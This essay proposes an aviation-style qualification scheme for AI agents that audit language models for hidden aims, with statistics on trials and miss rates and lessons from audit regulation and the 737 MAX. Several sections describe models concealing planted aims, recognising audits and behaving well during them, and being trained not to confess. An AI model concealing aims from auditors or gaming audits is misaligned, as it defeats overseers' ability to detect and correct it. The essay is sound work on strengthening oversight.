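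A tool can be worse than a person at judging any single contract and still improve the audit, because it can check every contract. Suppose that 20 of a company's 1,000 contracts have a revenue problem. Auditors who pick 40 contracts at random and find 95 per cent of the problems in them will find, on average, fewer than one of the 20. A tool that checks all 1,000 but detects only 60 per cent of the problems will find 12. Real auditors choose their samples more cleverly than at random, so the tool's advantage would be smaller.

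A random sample lets the auditors estimate how many problems remain in the contracts they did not read, which they cannot do from the tool's selection unless they know its miss rate. In the FRC's example, the auditors look for signs of a wider problem while they test the high-scoring contracts. A more direct check would be to test some of the contracts that the tool passed over. If they picked 60 of these at random and found nothing wrong, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the others had a problem.

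How leniently aviation would treat the contract tool depends on what else the firm changes. If the tool only helps auditors choose which contracts to test, and they do all their other work on revenue as before, the use resembles criterion 3. If the firm cuts that other work because it considers the tool's selection good enough, the use resembles criterion 2. The FRC's imaginary firm decides how much assurance it needs about revenue, subtracts what its other procedures provide, and works out how good the tool must be to supply the rest.

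This reasoning is sensible, but the FRC sets no fixed levels, lists of objectives or acceptable miss rate, and the word "judgement" appears at almost every step. Two firms could test the same tool, get the same results and reach opposite decisions. That flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but it also lets the firm that saves money by using the tool decide how many mistakes the tool can make.

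The FRC describes a limited release for firms that are unsure about a tool, in which a few teams try it before full certification, often while carrying out the usual procedures in full. The firm can then compare the tool's results with those of the usual work, as with a TQL-5 tool in aviation.

The FRC's advice on using several models is less convincing. The FRC suggests having one model review another's work, or having several attempt the same task, because different models have different abilities and biases. It does not warn that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

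Some mistakes arise even when the tool works perfectly. The FRC gives the example of a tool that searches contracts for leases and summarises what it finds. An auditor who mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contract may overlook another obligation that should appear in the accounts. Someone auditing an AI model could make the same error by assuming the model is safe in general because a test found no deception.

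### American rules on what to do with the results

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, has concentrated on how auditors use a tool's results. Its *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) covers audits in which software analyses electronic information. The new rules apply to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025.

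The amendments specify what auditors should consider when they investigate the items that a tool picks out. An auditor might use software to find every sale whose shipping date differs from the invoice date. If it finds hundreds, the auditor has to consider, for example, whether they indicate a risk that nobody had identified. The amendments also address the reliability of the data that goes into the tool, because investors worried that auditors relied too heavily on information from the company they were auditing.

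These rules do not specify how a firm should establish that the tool works. The PCAOB states that they do not address specific matters relating to artificial intelligence, or how a firm evaluates its tools as part of its quality control. The PCAOB's definition of a tool includes specialised software that generates information to aid an auditor's judgement, so it can cover a language model.

For a significant risk, such as fraud, an older PCAOB rule requires the auditor to carry out tests of details, which examine the items that make up an account. Comparing the account with a prediction is not enough. Suppose a tool predicts a hotel's income from the number of occupied rooms and finds that the accounts match. However accurate the prediction, the auditor must still examine items such as individual bookings. The rule works somewhat like aviation's overlapping checks, because one convincing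 result cannot replace all other checks. But auditors also use software to test every item in an account, so the rule does not guarantee that a person will do the second check.

A separate standard, the PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control*, covers whether a tool works. It requires firms to have policies that make their technology reliable and secure enough for their audits. A firm that gets a tool from another company must understand how that company develops and maintains it. These principles are reasonable, but the paragraphs on technology do not specify tests or set levels of requirements that get stricter as auditors rely more on a tool.

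Firms do not yet have to comply with the standard. PCAOB (2026) adopted changes to it in September, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission, and kept the effective date of 15 December 2026. None of the changes it listed concerns technology. In the meantime, Accounting Today's *PCAOB warns auditors about AI and PE* reports that the board's inspectors try to understand each firm's approach to technology and look at any tools that appear in the audit files they select.

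Christina Ho, a board member, has argued that this is not enough. She said the board had fallen behind and that firms needed clear guidance on validating models, documenting their use and controlling quality, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). The British guidance addresses much of this, but a firm that followed all of the guidance would still have to set its own pass mark.

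### Testing laboratories and the EU AI Act

The rule for testing laboratories is closer to what an AI auditor would need. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratory competence, requires a laboratory to validate any method it has developed itself, as extensively as the intended use demands. To be accredited, the laboratory must satisfy an outside body that it has done this, so it has less freedom than an audit firm that certifies its own tools.

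The same standard is less strict about ordinary software. A laboratory must validate the system that manages its data, but may treat commercial software in general use as sufficiently validated if it uses the software within its intended range. An AI agent that writes its own questions and grades the answers looks much more like a test method than a data system, but a laboratory could avoid most of the work of validating it by classifying it as ordinary commercial software.

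The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models posing systemic risk to evaluate those models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This requirement does not apply to outside auditors. It also only requires tools to match the best available, which is a weak guarantee while the best auditing agents still miss many of the flaws that researchers plant.

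## A qualification scheme for AI audit tools, worked through

Neither the EU AI Act nor the rules for financial auditors specify how good an AI audit tool must be before anyone relies on its results. DO-330 could fill that gap, because any field can adopt it by writing its own criteria for sorting tools and its own rule for assigning levels. The scheme below illustrates how to do this for tools that audit AI models. No regulator or standards body has adopted it, and its numbers are placeholders.

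### Earlier proposals to borrow from aviation

Several writers have recommended aviation's methods for governing AI, though none seems to have had audit tools in mind. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats DO-178C's documentation and outside validation as a model for making AI more transparent. It also notes that the comparison weakens because an AI system may gain unforeseen abilities or cause harm during development.

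In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want regulators to borrow aviation's use of numerical limits. A public authority would set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical test would then put an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate, without access to its internals. Their example from aviation is a limit of one failure in a billion hours for a function such as flight control.

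That limit applies to aircraft functions, but DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software. Demonstrating the limit by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Aviation therefore relies heavily on evidence about how engineers specified, built and checked the software. AI auditors have little evidence of that kind, so they cannot expect to meet aviation's failure limits.

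*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, June 2026) makes the most direct use of DO-330, but it concerns governance documents, not audit tools. One such document is a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model. Zietsman accepts that DO-178C does not work for AI systems, because nobody can trace their behaviour to requirements as engineers can with ordinary code. But the text of a governance document stays fixed, so a reviewer can check whether it defines success, sets limits and states when it expires.

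The idea of an expiry condition comes from DO-330's rules on reusing a tool. Zietsman scored 34 real documents and found no expiry condition in any of them. Zietsman also devised the scoring method, and acknowledges that this makes the results circular. This affects the expiry finding less than the overall scores, because other readers can easily check whether a document contains such a condition. Zietsman describes the analogy with tool qualification as structural, not functional, so the paper isn't evidence that an AI audit tool could qualify. But an audit tool also has written requirements and instructions, and these could include expiry conditions.

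*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is more guarded. It draws lessons from aviation and several other industries but does not claim that any is a gold standard to copy in every respect.

### Sorting one agent

Suppose a bank wants to deploy a language model that can move customers' money. An auditor's AI agent questions the model and reports finding no hidden aims, and the bank relies on this report in deciding to deploy the model. A hidden aim here means a goal that the developer did not intend and that the model pursues in some situations but does not disclose when asked.

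The auditor must first establish whether anyone checks the agent's output. As with any checker, reading the agent's report, or even its transcripts, would not count as a check. A person would have to search for hidden aims separately, and if someone does, the agent needs no qualification.

If nobody repeats the search, the auditor next considers what a faulty tool could do. The bank's agent could only miss a flaw, but some tools could also create one. A tool that retrains a model to remove unwanted behaviour might instead teach the model to hide it. The auditor also needs to know whether the bank will use a clean report to justify cancelling other checks, such as a search by human testers.

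The last consideration is how much harm a missed flaw could do. This depends largely on what the deployed model can access, so the same model could be a severe risk at a bank and a limited one at a film magazine. A company that is unsure of the severity should assume the worse case, because the model may have abilities that nobody foresaw. It should also reassess the severity whenever it gives the model new access.

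### A table for AI audit tools

The table gives the highest error rate a tool may have, followed by the number of independent trials it must complete without an error to show that it meets this limit. In the top row, an error means putting a flaw into the audited model. In the other rows, it means missing one.

| What the tool could do, and what the company claims | Severe: deaths, or losses that nobody can reverse | Serious: reversible harm to many people | Limited: inconvenience |
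|---|---|---|---|
| Could put a flaw into the audited model | 0.1% (2,995 trials) | 1% (299) | 5% (59) |
| Could miss a flaw, and its result justifies dropping other checks | 1% (299) | 5% (59) | 10% (29) |
| Could only miss a flaw | 5% (59) | 10% (29) | 10% (29) |

Three tools show how the table works.

| Tool | How the company uses it | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that examines the bank's model | A clean report replaces a two-week search by human testers | 1% (severe, middle row) |
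| A judge that scores a shopping assistant's conversations for deception | Human testers carry out their usual search as well | 10% (serious, bottom row) |
| A repair tool that retrains a model that writes film summaries | The company releases the retrained model without testing it again | 5% (limited, top row) |

Unlike in aviation's table, the requirements in the bottom row of the scheme's table get stricter as severity increases, because AI auditors cannot count on other checks to catch what a tool misses.

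A regulator could replace the placeholder percentages by working backwards from the number of flawed models it was willing to let through. If 1 model in 20 had a hidden aim, an agent with a miss rate of 5 per cent would pass a flawed model in 1 audit in 400, and an agent with a miss rate of 1 per cent in 1 audit in 2,000. The regulator would have to guess the 1-in-20 figure, because nobody knows how common hidden aims are. But it would at least have to state publicly how much risk it accepted, as Levy and Perl recommend.

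The bank could reduce the requirement from 299 trials to 59 by keeping the human search. DO-330 has a similar idea. Pothon describes a discussion of when an applicant can lower a tool's level, based on how much credit the applicant claims and how likely other activities are to detect the same errors. For an AI audit tool, the examiner could measure that likelihood in a trial by giving the human testers the same planted flaws as the agent and counting how many both missed.

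### How many trials the agent needs

If the agent misses a share p of all hidden aims, it finds all of n independent ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below p, the examiner needs enough trials that an agent with a miss rate of p would get a perfect score at most 5 per cent of the time. So (1 − p)ⁿ must be at most 0.05, which means n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

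For a miss rate of 5 per cent, the formula gives 58.4, so the agent needs 59 trials. It needs 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. For small miss rates, the number of trials is close to 3 divided by p.

The totals of 59 and 299 trials allow no misses. If the examiner allows one miss, the 59 trials become 93 and the 299 become 473. The examiner has to set the number of allowed misses before the test starts, because a company that could extend a failed test until the results improved would pass too easily. Repeated attempts cause the same problem. A tool that misses 5 per cent of flaws has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing the 59 trials, so a company that submitted ten equally poor tools would have about a 40 per cent chance that at least one passed. The examiner should therefore publish every attempt.

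A tool could also avoid all misses by reporting a hidden aim in every model, so the trial must include sound models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran a small trial of this kind. They trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as a risk factor that worked in the wrong direction. They mixed these with 8 clean models and had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audit each one three times without knowing which were flawed. They set the scoring rules in advance, and a program applied them.

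The agent found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But of the reported problems that the program could check, 60 per cent failed the check. Most of these were real irregularities too small to count, while 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A conventional script written for the three kinds of planted flaw found all 24. So if an auditor can describe a kind of flaw precisely, a script may be enough, and it would be much easier to qualify than the agent.

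### Why variants of one flaw are not independent trials

Liu and Yang counted their 72 runs as 24 trials. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the second and third added no information about how the agent would do on a different flaw. With 24 trials, the upper limit on the miss rate was 20 per cent. Counting all 72 runs would have lowered it to about 12 per cent.

Testing an agent on variants of one flaw causes the same problem. Suppose an examiner trains 59 models, each secretly loyal to a different country, and the agent finds every one because it always asks about foreign policy. The agent has shown that it can find one kind of flaw, but it may still miss a model that favours a company, because it never asks about products.

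The formula for a panel of correlated judges also applies to related runs. If there are n runs, with m on each flaw and a correlation of ρ between runs on the same flaw, they are equivalent to n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent trials. Sheshadri and colleagues made 896 runs with each set of tools, 64 on each behaviour. If the correlation were 0.5, those 896 runs would be equivalent to about 28 independent trials, one short of the lightest requirement in the table. If it were 1, they would be equivalent to 14.

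Some planted flaws may also be too weak to count. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 of the AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model. Only 7 passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had used a less strict test, confirming that their main models showed each behaviour more strongly than the original model did. But missing a behaviour that seldom appears is weak evidence against an agent. If only seven flaws are valid, even a perfect score is consistent with a miss rate of up to 35 per cent.

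*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that for a planted flaw to be realistic, the altered model should remain about as capable as the original, as well as showing the behaviour often. At least two of the earlier studies it lists, including Anthropic's work on hidden objectives, reported only how often the behaviour appeared. How researchers plant a flaw matters too. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) compared models that showed the same behaviour equally strongly but had learned it in different ways. A tool that describes a model's internal activity in words revealed the behaviour much better in some models than in others.

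The 299 flaws for the bank's agent would therefore have to differ in both content and planting method. No published collection has nearly that many such flaws. Ten organisations could each contribute 30, which would also make the trial less dependent on one team's habits. At present, though, a bigger obstacle than sample size is that the best published agents miss a large share of planted flaws and would fail well before the 299th trial. Auditors can still use these agents to look for flaws, as long as nobody treats a clean report as a reason to reduce other checks.

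### Updates, related models and the choice of examiner

If the developer changes the agent's underlying model, its instructions or the other tools it can use, the examiner should repeat the whole trial, because the user cannot trace which results the change might affect. The same is true of a new version of a black-box coverage analyser. The examiner also needs a steady supply of new, secret planted flaws, because the developer could otherwise tune the agent to find the old ones.

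When the bank's model changes, the agent's last report becomes out of date, but the agent may still be qualified. The auditor can run the same agent on the new version. But the qualification should lapse if the new model is much more capable than those in the trial, because it might conceal an aim better than they could. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that audit findings include the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions no longer apply.

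The scheme also needs a rule for an agent built on the same family of models as the system it audits, since the two may share blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, how many components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three is the audit's overall grade. An audit by a regulator's appointee would therefore get 0 if the auditor used the audited company's own model and relied on that model's account of itself.

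Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a measure from reliability engineering called the beta factor, the share of a checker's misses that come from a common cause. IEC 61508 expects a beta factor of roughly 0.5 to 5 per cent for electronic systems of dissimilar design. From the panel of nine AI judges that was equivalent to about two independent votes, they infer a figure of about 46 per cent for models from different companies. For two copies of the same model they assume 90 per cent, which nobody has tested. On these figures, an auditor from another company would catch about half of the faults that the audited system had missed in its own work, and one built on the same model would catch about a tenth. Even half is far below what engineers expect from dissimilar equipment.

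For severe risks, the scheme would therefore require the agent and the audited model to come from different families. If a company will not disclose what its model derives from, the auditor should assume the two are related. For lesser risks, the agent could belong to the same family if the trial also used models from that family. The measured miss rate would then reflect some of the blind spots they share. It would probably not reflect all of them, because planted flaws come from extra training and shared blind spots may have developed much earlier.

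Neither the agent's vendor nor the company that wants to deploy the model should run the trial. An outside laboratory could keep the planted flaws, run the trials and publish the results. The auditor would remain responsible for showing that the trial matched the intended use, as a tool's user does in aviation, and a named person would sign the final opinion. The laboratories also need a supervisor. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

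### "Trustworthy" has no specification

In aviation, two engineers with the same coding standard can usually agree on whether a piece of code follows it. No comparable standard exists for judging whether a model is trustworthy. For example, one of the behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues planted was flattering the user in a sensible and appropriate way, which some developers might not consider a flaw. An audit tool's miss rate is undefined unless people agree on what counts as a flaw.

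The scheme can avoid this only by claiming less. The agent's Tool Operational Requirements would list the kinds of hidden aim it must find, with a test for each. The check on the AuditBench models shows such tests are possible, because the researchers wrote down in advance how often a behaviour had to appear. A clean report would then mean the agent had found none of the listed aims.

This makes the miss rate meaningful, but the bank wants to know whether the model is safe, and the model may have a dangerous aim that nobody listed. DO-178C has the same limitation and relies on a separate safety process to compensate, which aviation has had decades to develop. AI auditors would have to build their list over time, for example by adding every serious flaw found after a model's release.

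### A model may react to the test

A language model may recognise an audit and behave well until it ends, whereas a flight program does not behave better when someone measures its test coverage. An audit tool's high score at finding planted flaws in models that make little effort to conceal their aims would then be poor evidence of how well it audits a model that does. Statistics based on random failure do not apply either. Levy and Perl designed their method for failures that arise naturally and exclude deliberate attacks, and a model that conceals an aim from its auditor is more like an attacker than a part that fails through wear.

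The examiner can train some of the models in the trial to recognise audits and behave well during them. Sheshadri and colleagues took a step in this direction by training their models not to confess, and the more effective of their two methods made the models harder to audit. The examiner could also measure how often the models in the trial identify the agent's conversations as tests.

Such a trial tests the agent against the best concealment the examiner knows how to produce. A more capable model might conceal things better, and a larger sample would not reveal this. I see no complete answer to this objection within the scheme. The objection is a good reason to keep protections that do not depend on the model's behaviour during an audit, such as a limit on how much money the bank's model can move without a person's approval.

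### Models change faster than approvals

An avionics company can use one version of a tool for years, but AI companies replace their models much more often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. If approval takes six months, the laboratory may finish qualifying an agent just as its developer withdraws the underlying model. Auditors would then have to choose between an outdated approved tool and a better unapproved one.

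The trial need not take long. In Liu and Yang's study, an audit typically took 16 minutes, so 299 audits would take about 80 hours in sequence and much less in parallel. Auditing a language model would take longer, but a laboratory with its planted flaws ready could probably test a new version within days.

Preparing the flaws is slower. When the audited models become much more capable, the laboratory has to plant new flaws in models of similar ability, which could take months and would need the AI companies' help. During that time the bank could still deploy its model, but it would have to keep the human search, much as an avionics company keeps its unit tests if it cannot qualify a proof tool at TQL-4. The audit would be slower and more expensive, so companies would press for exceptions.

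### People may trust a qualified tool too much

When an unqualified agent finds nothing, the bank's managers have reason to question the result. Once the agent has a certificate, they may stop questioning it and forget that the certificate covers only certain aims, planted by certain methods. A bank that cancels its other checks because its managers misunderstood the certificate could end up less safe than one with no audit agent at all.

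On the other hand, people may already trust unqualified agents too much, and without a trial they have no measured miss rate to check that trust against. Every clean report could state the agent's highest likely miss rate, the kinds of aim it looked for and the checks the bank must keep. Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether this would help. They could give two groups of managers the same clean report, one with the statement and one without, and compare how many in each group decide to cancel the human search.

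### Delegated oversight failed at Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave faulty readings. The FAA had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39 per cent of the employees representing the FAA reported undue pressure from management, and 29 per cent feared the consequences of raising safety concerns.

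The US House of Representatives' transport committee listed "conflicted representation" among the five main factors in its report on the 737 MAX, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) says the committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's behest. The aircraft had met the FAA's requirements, but the committee's chairman said it was "compliant and not safe", as Good Morning America reported.

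AI companies would be in an even stronger position than Boeing. They employ many of the people who understand the models, build many of the audit tools, and face no regulator with the FAA's experience. Delegation went badly wrong even under a mature system, so a new one copied from it might do little more than give companies official approval.

These failures concerned design assumptions, commercial pressure and supervision, not tool qualification. Levy and Perl write that no commercial crash on record has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. The 737 MAX crashes are consistent with that claim, because MCAS broadly did what Boeing had specified and the specification was dangerous. The claim offers little reassurance to an AI auditor, who has even less reason to believe that the specification is right.

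The crashes are a strong argument against letting a company qualify the tool that will clear its own model, but a weaker one against qualification itself, because without a scheme the company alone decides whether the tool is good enough. Congress responded in 2020 by limiting self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthening whistleblower protections, but it kept the certification system.

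An outside examiner would not be enough, however. At the FAA, managers overruled experts who objected. The laboratory should therefore publish its results before the company decides whether to deploy, so that nobody can quietly set aside a failed trial. It also needs to be able to afford people who know how to plant realistic flaws. Otherwise it will have to get the flaws from the AI companies, which would then be writing the test for the tools that audit them.
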